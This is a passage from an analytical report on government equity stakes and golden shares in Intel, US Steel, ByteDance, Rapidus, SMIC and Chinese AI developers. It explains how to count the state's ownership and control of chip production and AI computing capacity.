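This promise strengthens Intel's directors against its other shareholders. If investors who oppose the board made a proposal that required a majority of the shares taking part, they would need about 1,986 million votes at the May 2026 turnout. Because the department's shares would all be against them, they would have to win 54% of everyone else's votes instead of just over half. Intel warned investors that the arrangement would reduce other stockholders' influence over the choice of directors.

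The department may vote as it likes on three kinds of proposal:

- those that would have Intel break the agreement or the warrants;
- those that seek to end Intel's relationship with any part of the federal government, or would materially harm it;
- those that would materially harm Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrants.

It also never has to vote in a way that breaks the law. The second exception matters most, because many decisions by a large chipmaker could harm its relationship with some part of the federal government. The department could clearly vote freely on leaving Secure Enclave, but it is less clear whether it could do so on a merger that the Defense Department disliked. Even if it could, the government would have 5.5% of the votes and could not block the merger alone. These exceptions therefore don't give the government a veto, unlike its special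 share in US Steel.

The promise is also less secure than one from a private investor, because the department may amend the agreement without Intel's consent, though only as far as a later federal statute requires. If Congress passed a law requiring the department to vote independently, Intel would have no contractual defence. The president can't do the same by order, since the clause covers only changes in statutes.

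For a count of voting power, the best entry is "5.5%, pledged to the board except on listed matters". A plain 5.5% would suggest that officials choose how to vote at every meeting, while zero would hide the listed matters on which they can.

### Board seats and information

On the fifth question, Intel called the stake "passive ownership" in the press release announcing the deal and said the government would have no board seat and no other governance or information rights. The department's shares therefore don't entitle it to appoint a director, send an observer to board meetings or demand internal forecasts.

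Officials may still learn a good deal in other ways. Intel has to perform work and send invoices before it gets Secure Enclave money, so the government must see something of that programme. An analyst should record this access under the defence contract, because the government would have it without owning any shares.

### Warrants and conditions

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The department has warrants for 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each, but it can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, the division that manufactures chips, falls below 51%. An internal reorganisation doesn't trigger them. The warrants expire in August 2030 and carry no votes until the department exercises them.

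Simply adding 240.5 million shares to the government's holding would overstate the warrants even if Intel sold the foundry. The department wouldn't pay $20 a share and collect the full number. Intel would choose between handing over the department's profit in cash and handing it over in shares. With a market price of $95, the profit is $75 a share:

- in cash, 240.5 million × $75 = about $18.0 billion, and no new shares;
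- in shares, 240.5 million × 75/95 = about 190 million shares.

If Intel settled the warrants in shares after the department had received every escrowed share, the government's stake would be about 11.1%, while a cash settlement would leave it at 8.0%. The actual figure for a share settlement would depend on Intel's average share price over 15 trading days at the time of the sale. In July 2026, Intel expected that the warrants would not become exercisable, so a count of current holdings should exclude them and give the 11.1% separately as a high estimate.

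The warrants also matter today, because a bill of $18 billion, or the equivalent in new shares, gives Intel's directors a strong reason to keep the foundry. Whether to make its own chips is about as large a decision as Intel faces, so the warrants affect its general policy without giving the government a vote on it. They don't amount to control, because Intel can still sell the foundry and accept the cost.

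The deal also removed conditions that the government had attached to its grants. Before August 2025, Intel had to reach project milestones before it was paid, follow certain workforce policies, and share with the government some of the cash that each project generated above a threshold. The closing ended all three, apart from workforce rules that the law requires anyway. Restrictions remained on:

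- expanding chip production in certain foreign countries;
- joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities;
- sales of control to certain foreign or prohibited buyers;
- spending the awards abroad, or on dividends and share buybacks.

If Intel breaks these restrictions, the department may be able to reclaim some or all of the money. Measured by ownership alone, the state's tie to Intel grew from nothing to 5.9% at closing. But over the same few days, the government gave up its power to withhold money until Intel met a construction milestone. That power may have given the government more say over Intel's factories than its shares do.

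The $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave could appear twice in the same comparison, as a defence contract and as payment for shares. Intel first planned to book these payments as a government grant, but SEC staff objected, and Intel now treats them as proceeds from issuing shares. A table of public money should list the sum once, as payment for shares, with a note that Intel must do defence work to earn it.

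### Can a shareholder that also regulates be passive?

The terms above support treating the stake as passive. The government can't choose Intel's directors, must normally vote as the board advises, and has no right to see the board's papers. Under the national-accounts test, a 5.5% stake on these terms plainly leaves Intel a private corporation. A pension fund with the same number of shares and no voting promise would be freer to oppose the board.

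The reply is that a government is never passive when it is a company's largest shareholder and also writes the rules the company works under. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Intel's own filing on the deal. Intel warned investors that the government might become its largest stockholder, might have different interests from theirs, and had "substantial additional powers" over laws and regulations affecting the company. Intel wrote that these facts together might limit its ability to pursue deals that would benefit stockholders, partly because other companies might not want to get involved. Intel, which earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, also warned that foreign subsidy laws might now apply to it.

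The government does have influence over Intel, but most of it doesn't come from the shares. The United States could restrict Intel's exports, tax it or investigate it before taking the stake in August 2025, and it can do the same to chipmakers in which it owns nothing. If regulatory power made a shareholder a controller, the government would control Intel with a single share, whether or not it bought the other 290 million.

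The shares do give officials a financial reason to favour Intel over its rivals when they award contracts or grant export licences, because each $1 rise in Intel's share price adds about $290 million to the value of the government's holding. That could be a serious problem for competitors and for fair regulation. But it could give Intel influence over the government as easily as it gives the government influence over Intel, and it isn't evidence that officials set Intel's policy.

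Intel's chip production belongs in the private column, with a note that the state has influence. It would no longer belong there if evidence showed that officials had used their position to decide what Intel builds or whom it supplies, regardless of what the agreement allows.

### Other American stakes, and MP Materials

Intel is the best-known of many such deals. A tracker by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, listed 30 deals worth $26.7 billion by July 2026. Such a total helps show how common the practice has become, but it shows little about what the government holds. The government's Intel shares alone were worth more than $26.7 billion at the August offering price, though it had paid less than a quarter of their value at that price. The total also doesn't distinguish common stock from warrants, or stakes with conditions from those without.

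In July 2025 MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California and makes magnets from them, announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which the department can convert into common shares. The department also received a warrant. The widely reported stake of about 15% assumes that the department converts all the preferred stock and exercises the whole warrant, so, like the reported Intel stake, it is a possible future holding.

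The stake came with price and purchase guarantees. The department promised MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for its main rare-earth product, a compound of neodymium and praseodymium. If the market price were $60, the department would pay the other $50. It also promised to ensure that defence or commercial customers bought every magnet from a planned new factory for ten years after its completion.

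The guarantee probably does more than the shares to get that factory built, because it removes much of the risk of falling prices. A 15% shareholder can lose its investment but doesn't normally promise to cover a company's revenue shortfall. An analyst who recorded only the 15% stake would miss the guarantee, which is the government's largest commitment.

The guarantee is strong evidence of public funding but weaker evidence of government control. National accountants treat a dominant public customer as a possible sign of control, and a firm that relies on one buyer for its income has good reason to listen to that buyer. But a binding ten-year price guarantee also protects the company, because the government can't threaten to stop buying as easily as it could if it bought year by year. The equity and the guarantee should have separate entries, since either could end while the other continued.

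### Two proposals for AI laboratories

The same six questions apply to stakes that don't exist yet, and the answers are very different for two American proposals. One is the 5% government stake in OpenAI discussed in the early talks that The Irish Times reported. The other is Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own 50% of AI laboratories, with votes and representation on their boards.

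The denominator would matter even more here than at Intel. A company that creates new shares for the government must issue 5.3 for every 100 that already exist to give it a 5% stake, and 100 for every 100 to give it half. If a law instead required new shares equal to 50% of existing shares, the kind of calculation that matches Intel's 9.9%, the government would own 50 shares out of 150, or one-third. The law's wording would therefore determine whether the government owned half the company, just short of a majority, or a smaller minority stake.

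A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government a claim on future profits but almost no power to direct the company, even if the shares carried votes. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can replace them. The stake could matter more if it came with a board seat, access to unreleased models or a veto over some decisions, so those terms deserve more attention than the percentage.

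The Sanders proposal would give the government power as well as profit, though a 50% stake isn't automatically control. National accountants look for a majority of votes, and exactly half isn't a majority. In practice, half would usually be enough because some shareholders don't vote. If turnout were 79%, as at Intel, and the government cast all its votes, it would have 63% of the votes cast. Board seats would add to its power, and six seats out of ten, a majority, would add more than two.

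Founders' special shares could leave a government with much less control than its equity stake suggests. Take a company with 90 million ordinary shares and 10 million founder's shares that carry ten votes each, for 190 million votes in all. If it issued 100 million ordinary shares to the government, the state would own half the company but have only 100 million of 290 million votes, or 34%. The founder would also have 34% of the votes, with only 5% of the shares. The terms of a public stake meant to bring control therefore have to specify half the votes or a majority of the board, not just half the shares.

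The two proposals differ much more in a count based on control than in one based on ownership. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by ownership would credit the government with ten times as much for a 50% stake as for a 5% stake. Counting by control, the 5% stake would add nothing to the public total, while a 50% stake with enough votes and directors to decide OpenAI's general policy would add all 1.7 million H100e that the company was using at the end of 2025.

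## Reading a golden share or other special right

A golden share gives a government powers that don't depend on how much of the company it owns. In US Steel's case, those powers come from specific rights in the company's charter, the legal document that sets its basic rules. According to the law firm Cravath, the US government has a single share in US Steel, which it can't sell and which brings it no economic benefit. President Donald Trump said in June 2025 that the share "gives you total control", as Bloomberg's *Trump Says US Government Will Get ‘Golden Share’ in US Steel* (2025) reported. Neither description shows what the charter rights let the government do.

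An analyst therefore has to read the charter and list every right that comes with the share. Each right is one of three types:

- A veto lets the state stop something that the company wants to do.
- An appointment right lets the state choose a director or manager, who usually has to decide things together with others.
- A power to direct lets the state order the company to do something that it hasn't proposed.

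The list should also show which subjects each right covers, when it expires, who exercises it and which legal entity issued the share. The last step is to look for evidence that each right has been used. A right that has changed a company's decision is better evidence of influence than an untested right with the same wording.

### US Steel's ten consent rights

US Steel has no AI capability to count, but it gave the US government its first golden share, and a future government could ask a chipmaker or an AI laboratory for similar terms. Trump made the share a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy US Steel in June 2025, after President Joe Biden had blocked the purchase. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the charter clause, which lists ten things that US Steel can't do without written consent:

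| US Steel needs consent to | Main exceptions and end dates |
|---|---|
| Change its charter | Changes that its security agreement with the government allows |
| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad | None |
| Reduce, waive or delay promised investments | Depends on the company receiving permits quickly |
| Close, idle or sell a plant | Temporary idling and events beyond its control; ends in June 2027 for the Granite City plant and June 2035 for others |
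| Fail to follow federal recommendations on trade actions | None |
| Make a major purchase of a US business that competes with it or its suppliers | None |
| Sell steel on the spot market at an average of less than 85% of a price index over six months | None |
| Accept direct financial aid from the Japanese government | Loans on commercial terms; aid for research in Japan |
| Cut employees' base salaries | Ends in June 2030 |
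| Make major changes to where it gets raw materials and steel in the US | Changes meant to benefit the company or its customers |

The right over trade actions works as a power to direct, though all ten rights look like vetoes. If US Steel needs permission not to follow a recommendation, officials can give it an order by making a recommendation and refusing that permission. This power covers only trade actions, which presumably means legal cases against imported steel.

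Some of the other rights are weaker than they look. The price floor applies only to spot sales, which made up 24% of sales in US Steel's flat-rolled business and 44% in its mini mills in 2024, according to S&P Global (2025). The sourcing right has an exception for changes meant to benefit the company, which could cover nearly any change managers want to make.

The government also appoints one director and approves two others, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This lets officials see the board's work, but one director can't outvote the rest.

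The ten items don't cover who runs US Steel, which products it makes or which customers it serves. They also don't stop the company from moving jobs to non-union plants in the US, which was a chief concern of the United Steelworkers during the takeover, as Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) explains.

Summaries of the deal don't fully match the charter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's public list of the government's rights included a veto over moving production or jobs abroad, but none of the charter's ten items mentions one. The veto could be in the security agreement, which is confidential, or in another version of the charter. *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President* (Trump, 2025) cites the "Sixth" version and a different article number, so an analyst should note which version a claim comes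 from.

Accounts also differ on who holds the share. In a November 2025 letter, Trump states that he holds it. He named William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights, and David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. *When Washington Takes a Stake*, by the investment bank Jefferies, lists the Treasury as the holder. The difference matters only for a count by agency, because the rights belong to the US executive branch either way.

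The deal's consent rights are state powers, even if one official has unusual discretion over them. Techdirt objects that the deal gives power to Trump personally and not to the state, since the charter names him, but he has the rights only while he is president. At any other time they belong to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

### The Granite City plant

The government used its golden share as leverage within three months of getting it. In early September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that it would stop operations there in November but keep paying them. Lutnick phoned the chief executive, Dave Burritt, and said that he wouldn't allow the shutdown and that Trump would use the golden share, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). US Steel reversed its decision within days.

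AP's *US Steel changes course and will keep processing raw steel* (2025) noted that the company didn't publicly explain the reversal. But TribLive reported that the White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". That statement and the timing are strong evidence that the veto changed what US Steel did.

It also shows that a search for formal vetoes could miss the most important cases, because a phone call may be enough to stop a company without a formal refusal. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, treats the episode as an exercise of the veto, but the White House described only a threat to use it.

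Granite City had stopped making its own steel in 2023 and only processed slabs from elsewhere. The government preserved that work, but its veto over closures didn't let it order a furnace back into service. U. S. Steel restarted one in March 2026, with about 400 new employees, and credited customer demand (U. S. Steel, 2026). The company might have had political reasons too, but the restart isn't good evidence of state direction.

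### What a veto lets a state do

The power to block a decision is different from the power to direct one. Suppose an AI laboratory uses 20% of its chips for government work, and the government wants 60%. If the government has a veto over any change to the split, it can stop the laboratory from lowering the 20% share, but the veto doesn't let it order an increase to 60%.

If managers propose cutting government work from 20% to 5%, officials can veto the cut. If managers propose raising it to 40%, officials can accept. But officials can't get 60% unless managers propose it, because a veto only lets them choose between the company's proposal and the existing arrangement. With a power to direct, they could order 60%.

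A veto over ending an activity is more intrusive than a veto over starting one. A government that can stop a company from closing a plant can effectively make the company pay to keep it open. An AI laboratory subject to a similar veto might have to keep running a data centre it wanted to shut, though it would still choose which models to train there.

Officials with vetoes over many subjects can also bargain. Suppose the same laboratory needs consent to sell an old data centre, and officials will agree only if it raises government work to 60%. The laboratory could refuse and keep the data centre, so this condition is weaker than an order, but it could be a powerful incentive if the sale were worth billions of dollars. The Harvard Law Review comment praises the flexibility of golden shares because a company can try to persuade officials not to use a veto, but officials can also use those conversations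 to ask for something in return.

The subject of a veto matters as much as its strength:

- **Headquarters.** A laboratory that can't leave Pittsburgh can still train any model and sell it to anyone, so this veto is almost no evidence about who directs its AI work.
- **Sales of chips or of the company.** The state can keep the capability in the country or out of a rival's hands, but it can't decide how the company uses it.
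- **Model releases.** The state can keep a model from the public, which is real power over one important decision, but can't choose what the laboratory trains next.
- **Content.** A say over what a model may tell its users could affect training as well as the finished product.
- **Senior appointments.** The chief executive makes or approves most later decisions, so a say over that job can affect all the others.

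An AI laboratory with US Steel's charter should therefore still be classified as private. It couldn't cancel promised data centres or close existing ones without the government's consent, but its managers would still decide which models to build and whom to serve. The classification would change if officials used their vetoes so often that managers routinely asked them what to propose.

It is also unclear how well the government could enforce its rights. Under US Steel's charter, any listed act taken without consent is void. That could work well against a merger, which takes effect through a legal filing, but declaring a plant closure void would not restart the plant. In *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his ‘golden share’?*, Bauerle Danzman (2025) called the government's enforcement options "relatively weak". The Granite City reversal suggests that a company with much else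 to lose may comply anyway.

A government can have similar rights without holding a share. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers, often requires companies to sign security agreements before it approves a deal. These agreements have required companies to keep operations in the US, guarantee supplies to the government or accept a government-approved director. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who worked on these reviews, told S&P Global that the US Steel terms were "not that different from what CFIUS often does". Because such agreements are usually confidential, a list of golden shares will miss some companies with comparable obligations.

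### ByteDance's 1% stake

Chinese officials call their version "special management shares". President Xi Jinping encouraged their use in 2013, according to Sayari (2026), a company that analyses corporate records. Under his proposal, a government fund would take a small stake in a large media company or its subsidiary. The company could then raise private and foreign money without the government losing all its influence.

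The best-known example is at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which also develops AI models. In April 2021, an investment company with three state owners took a 1% stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary since renamed Beijing Douyin Information Services. It paid 2 million yuan (about $309,000), according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*.

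At that price the whole subsidiary would be worth about $31 million, a tiny amount for an important part of one of the world's largest private technology companies. The price was exactly 1% of the subsidiary's registered capital, the amount its owners formally commit to it. This suggests that the state wanted the rights and cared little about the return.

The Chinese state's 1% stake is in a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, though it is often mistakenly described as 1% of ByteDance itself. ByteDance kept the other 99%, and the deal gave the state no shares in TikTok or in the parent company in the Cayman Islands, as Yang and Goh (2021) reported for Reuters. A person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that ByteDance had negotiated to put the investment in the subsidiary instead of the holding company, according to BusinessLive's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of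 ByteDance* (2021).

The subsidiary holds some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. It is unclear whether it also owns AI models or computing power. Suppose the ByteDance group had 500,000 H100e and the subsidiary owned 50,000 of them. Counting by ownership, the state's 1% stake in the subsidiary would amount to 500 H100e, not 5,000. If another ByteDance company owned all the chips, the state's share would be zero. Without evidence about the subsidiary's assets, the state's share should be recorded as "unknown" rather than as 1% of everything ByteDance has.

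The board seat matters more than the 1% stake. The state investor could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose an official named Wu Shugang. The other two directors can outvote him if the board decides by simple majority, but he can veto any decision that requires all three votes. An analyst would need the subsidiary's articles of association to find out which decisions, if any, require unanimity.

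His influence may also go beyond his vote. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a Financial Times report that he has a say over business strategy, which is potentially much broader than control of content. But "a say" could mean anything from joining a discussion to approving each plan, so the report doesn't establish that he can direct ByteDance's AI work.

The social media company Weibo has an arrangement like ByteDance's. It disclosed in a US securities filing that a state investor had invested in one of its subsidiaries in April 2020 and could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, Gadgets 360 reported. A company's own filing is stronger evidence of such a right than an anonymous source.

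Oster and Osawa reported in 2021 that Chinese investors and lawyers expected Alibaba and Tencent to be next, as part of a government effort to increase its oversight of social media and news. Any stake in an Alibaba or Tencent subsidiary needs its own entry, because the terms might differ from ByteDance's. Both groups run cloud computing and media businesses, and a state share in a video subsidiary wouldn't give the state formal rights over chips that a separate cloud subsidiary owned.

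### Do Chinese golden shares add to the state's power?

Some observers think these shares give the Chinese state influence inside the firm. A state-appointed director can see plans in advance and object while they are still easy to change, whereas a regulator often learns of a decision after the company has made it. Bloomberg's *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance With Rare China Board Seat* (2021) reported, for example, that the ByteDance seat gave Beijing "even more sway and insight".

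The opposing view is that the shares mainly formalise powers that regulators already had. Around the time of the ByteDance deal, Chinese authorities were opening antitrust investigations into technology companies, cancelling their deals and issuing new rules for them, none of which required a board seat. A media company that depends on state licences would have good reason to follow official instructions even if the state owned none of its shares.

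The first view is more convincing about information, since a director can routinely see things that a regulator would have to request, but the second is more convincing about command. Showing that the shares add command would require a Chinese case like Granite City, in which a state director or shareholder changed a decision that regulators had left alone. Comparing similar companies with and without state directors would also help, although the state may have placed directors at the companies it already watched most closely.

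For a count of AI capability, the second view is the safer starting point. The known facts about ByteDance justify noting that the state has influence over a media subsidiary, but not moving the group's computing power to the public column. A say over content could matter more as AI models become part of apps such as Douyin, because officials could then affect how a widely used model answers questions. But the power to restrict a chatbot's answers would not let them use the group's chips for other purposes.

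If a 1% stake and one of three board seats in a subsidiary make ByteDance state-controlled, then US Steel probably is too, since the US government has a director at the company itself and ten published consent rights. There may be other reasons to treat the two companies differently, such as Communist Party committees inside Chinese firms, but those reasons need evidence beyond the golden share.

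### Rapidus, where the state's votes can rise

The Japanese government's rights at Rapidus, a company that aims to mass-produce advanced chips, are the strongest of the three cases. The government holds ordinary votes, a golden share and shares that can gain votes if the company gets into trouble. It invested through a public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and the terms changed within four months:

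| | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total state investment | ¥100 billion | ¥250 billion |
| State's votes in normal times | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| State's votes if the company is in difficulty | Up to 40% | Up to 60% |

*Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (Jiji Press) gives the February terms, and *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* (Adnkronos, 2026) gives the June voting terms. An analyst who used the February report would miss the most important change, which is that the government can now get a majority.

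The state's maximum vote roughly follows its share of the money. In February, the government invested ¥100 billion and 32 companies invested ¥167.6 billion, so the state supplied 37% of the total. After its second investment, the government had supplied ¥250 billion of the ¥417.6 billion total, or 60%, ignoring any smaller or later private investments. It has supplied most of the money but limits itself to about a ninth of the votes in normal times.

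The golden share adds a veto over important management decisions. These include the appointment of directors, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025), and the choice of chief executive, mergers and alliances, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus*. These decisions are much closer to general policy than the location of a headquarters is. The government can't install its own candidate, but it can keep rejecting the company's candidates until the company proposes one the government likes.

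The stated purpose of the 11.5% limit is to leave Rapidus under private leadership. Asia Business Daily cites a Nikkei analysis that the government designed its special rights for a management crisis or an attempted foreign takeover. If the government uses them only in those cases, private shareholders and managers will run the company in ordinary years, and a count based on control should treat it as private.

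However, the government may be able to influence whether a crisis happens. According to Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026), it plans to give Rapidus another ¥631.5 billion in subsidies, about two and a half times what it has invested in shares. If it withheld that money, Rapidus could get into financial difficulty, and the government's share of the votes could then rise to 60%. The government would have little reason to damage a project that it calls vital to the national interest, but managers who know it could do so would be unwise to ignore its wishes. It therefore matters a great deal exactly how "difficulty" is defined and who decides when it has begun.

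If Rapidus eventually makes 10,000 wafers a month, counting by ownership would give the state about 6,000 of them, assuming its shares carry the same profit rights per yen as everyone else's. Counting by ordinary votes would give it 1,150. Counting by control would give it all 10,000 if its vetoes over senior appointments already let it set general policy, and none if they don't.

Whether the state controls Rapidus is a close call. Under the national-accounts test, several weaker signs can together amount to control. The state has a veto over Rapidus's leaders and is its largest shareholder, and the company depends heavily on public money. The most defensible entry for now is "private, with possible state control", with the company's production included in a high estimate of the public total. If the government's share of the votes rose to 60%, all of that production would count as public.

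## Tracing ownership through state investment funds

Governments often buy into AI firms through funds, so the state may not appear on a firm's list of shareholders. Many of these funds are limited partnerships, in which limited partners supply nearly all the capital and take most of the profit. A general partner, who may supply almost none of the capital, decides what to buy, when to sell and how to vote the fund's shares. A government can therefore supply most of a fund's capital as a limited partner without making these decisions. It can also act as general partner of a fund that other investors paid for.

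### Two ways to trace a stake

Multiplying the percentages along a chain of owners gives the state's cash-flow rights. If a state owns 60% of a fund and the fund owns 10% of a firm, the state has a claim on 60% × 10% = 6% of the firm's profits.

Whoever controls a fund casts all of its votes, so a state with 60% of the votes in a fund that holds 10% of a firm's votes can direct the full 10%, rather than 6%. An analyst can trace control by checking who can outvote everyone else at each link in the chain. Here the state can outvote the fund's other owners, but the fund can't outvote the firm's other shareholders, so the state doesn't have a majority at the firm.

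Suppose instead that the state owns 51% of the fund and the fund owns 51% of the firm. The state has only 26% of the firm's cash flow, but it controls the firm because each link is a majority stake. With four links of 51% each, the state would have under 7% of the cash flow and still control the firm.

These examples assume that votes in the fund follow the money, which is often untrue of a partnership. The table shows how much computing power each method would attribute to the state if the firm had 100,000 H100e:

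| State's position in the fund | Fund's stake in the firm | Counted by cash flow | Counted by control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of capital and votes | 10% | 6,000 | 0 |
| 51% of capital and votes | 51% | 26,010 | 100,000 |
| Limited partner with 99% of capital, private general partner | 51% | 50,490 | 0 |
| General partner with 1% of capital | 51% | 510 | 100,000 |

A state that invests as a limited partner scores zero for control only under some partnership agreements. The state may control the fund if the agreement lets it replace the general partner at will or gives it a majority on the committee that approves investments.

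A state can also hold stakes in the same firm through several routes. Its cash-flow rights are then the sum of its rights through each route, and its votes are the sum of the blocks that public bodies control. The main risk is counting a holding twice. An analyst who has already attributed a fund's whole stake to the state shouldn't also add the shares in the fund held by the government agencies that financed it.

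### SMIC's state shareholders

SMIC, the largest contract chipmaker in mainland China, has state shareholders of several kinds. The capability at issue is chip production, as with Intel. The stakes below come from SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) and describe June 30, 2026:

| Shareholder | Stake in SMIC |
|---|---|
| CICT, a state-owned telecoms equipment group | 13.50% |
| China IC Fund, the first national chip fund | 6.80% |
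| China IC Fund II, the second national chip fund | 1.49% |
| E-Town Capital, owned by a Beijing development zone | 0.75% |
| Guoxin Investment, a state-owned investor | 0.51% |
| Two investment companies owned by the city of Beijing | 0.29% |
| **Total** | **23.3%** |

The total is a minimum, because a nominee company holds 55% of SMIC's shares for investors not named on the share register, and some of them could also be state bodies.

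SMIC's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction*, a January 2026 circular to investors, describes the first chip fund as a company with 16 shareholders. The Finance Ministry is the largest, with 36.47%. Multiplying that by the fund's 6.80% stake in SMIC gives the ministry only 2.5% of SMIC's cash flow. According to the circular, the fund is "not regarded as a subsidiary" of its largest shareholder.

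The state controls the fund. The fund's six largest shareholders after the ministry are a state bank's investment arm, the state tobacco company, E-Town Capital, the parent of China Mobile, and financial groups owned by Shanghai and Wuhan. Together with the ministry, they own 95.2%. Adding these holdings together, as national accounts do, makes the fund clearly public. Through the fund, the state has a claim on at least 6.5% of SMIC's cash flow and controls all of the fund's votes in SMIC, 6.80% of the total.

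The two chip funds also have the same manager, Sino IC Capital, and four directors in common. Their votes are therefore best treated as one block of 8.3%.

A Beijing partnership called Semi Investment Center owns another 1.17% of SMIC. A city-owned fund holds about 51% of the partnership, but a private individual, Jiang Mingming, ultimately owns its managing partner. SMIC classifies these shares as "non-state-owned", which makes sense if the question is who votes them. In a count of cash-flow rights, about 0.6% of SMIC (51% × 1.17%) should still go to the state.

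#### Does the state control SMIC?

State bodies hold far less than a majority of SMIC's shares, and its annual reports have described it as having no controlling shareholder. But no other shareholder has a stake close to theirs. CICT and the first chip fund are the only shareholders listed with 5% or more.

At a turnout of 79%, the level at Intel's 2026 meeting, the state bodies would cast 30% of the votes. Shareholders who wanted to defeat them would need 71% of the other votes. That would be possible if the state bodies proposed something plainly bad for the company, but difficult on an ordinary question such as the choice of a director.

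The state shareholders also have four representatives on the nine-member board. The first chip fund nominated two of them, one of whom is its vice president, and the other two have held senior posts at CICT. The remaining five directors are the chairman and four independent directors, so the state shareholders' representatives can't win a vote on their own.

This argument assumes that CICT, the chip funds and the Beijing investors would vote together. They answer to different parts of the state and could disagree, for example about whether to build a factory in Beijing or Shanghai. A count of what government as a whole holds should still combine their votes, though someone studying how Chinese industrial policy is made would have good reason to count them separately.

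The evidence favours state control of SMIC but doesn't prove it, so the best classification is "probable state control". SMIC's production then counts towards the main estimate of the public total but not towards a low estimate. The case for state control is stronger than it is for Rapidus in normal times because the state's block of votes is about twice as large, although SMIC's state shareholders have no published veto.

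#### One factory, before and after a share swap

SMIC's largest transaction of 2026 shows how much an ownership count can change while the factory stays the same. Until June, SMIC owned 51% of SMNC, a subsidiary that makes chips in Beijing. The first chip fund owned 32%, three other state investors together owned 8%, and Semi Investment Center owned 9%. SMIC then bought the outside investors' 49%, paying with 547 million new SMIC shares.

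Before the swap, the state held 40% of SMNC directly. It also held about 21% of SMIC, which owned 51% of SMNC, and this gave the state about another 11% of SMNC. Its total share was about 51%, not counting Semi Investment Center. After the swap, SMIC owned all of SMNC, so the state's share of the factory equaled its share of SMIC, about 23%.

If the factory made 100,000 wafers a month, the share exchange would have cut the state's portion, counted by cash flow, from about 51,000 wafers to 23,000. In return for its large share of this one factory, the state received a small share of all SMIC's factories. A count by control would not have changed, because SMIC held a majority of SMNC before and after the exchange.

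The deal also shows why ownership stakes should be reported with a date. In January, SMIC calculated that the first chip fund would own 8.39% of the company after the deal. The fund sold Hong Kong shares in the meantime, and by the end of June it owned 6.80%.

### Zhipu and its local-government investors

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, develops large language models and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* describes the company as strongly backed by "Beijing-linked investors". That phrase is too vague to measure state ownership, because it could refer to the national government, the city of Beijing or private firms with official connections, and it includes no percentage.

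During 2025, Zhipu took money from government-owned investors in four other cities: Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai. A record of ownership should list each investor separately, but a test of state control should add their stakes together, as it does for SMIC.

The founders' votes are a useful benchmark. DIGITIMES, citing Zhipu's pre-listing filings, reported that the company had no single controlling shareholder and that its effective controllers were Tang Jie, a co-founder, and Liu Debing, the chairman. Tang owned 7.41% directly. Liu owned 0.26% and controlled another 17.40% of the votes through a holding platform, a company or partnership set up to hold shares for others.

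If Tang and Liu vote together, they have 25.1% of the votes. If four city investors had 3% each, they would have 12% in total, less than half the founders' share, and they would have to agree to vote as a block. The state could outvote the founders only if its investors held much more than 12% or persuaded most of the private shareholders to vote with them.

Liu's platform also separates votes from profits, but in the founders' favour. He could cast 17.40% of the votes without a claim to 17.40% of the profits, since much of the money may belong to the other people in the platform. An analyst who looked only at cash flow would therefore underestimate his control and overestimate that of a government that was a passive limited partner.

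These figures are from April 2025. Later investment rounds and the sale of 37.4 million new shares in the listing will have reduced the percentage held by every shareholder who didn't buy more. A count should use the shareholder table in the final prospectus and trace each institution in it to its owners, because a fund with a private-sounding name can have a city government as its main limited partner.

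City governments also have their own goals. Local funds in China commonly require the funds they finance to invest a certain amount in the city, so a firm that wants the money may have to open an office or a data centre there. Like the headquarters veto at US Steel, such a condition is weak evidence of who directs the firm's AI work. A comparison should classify Zhipu as private and note its local-government investment.

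### DeepSeek's non-voting investors

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI model developers, accepted outside investors for the first time in 2026. It raised about 51 billion yuan in a round that closed in the summer and about 105.5 billion yuan in another that closed in the autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the autumn round included "some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions". Those institutions did invest, but they got almost no formal power over the company.

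Nearly all the outside money went into two limited partnerships, one for each funding round, which then bought shares in DeepSeek. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* that both have the same general partner, a company 99% owned by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. That company's share of the second partnership is 0.0001%. 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that the investors in both partnerships have no votes.

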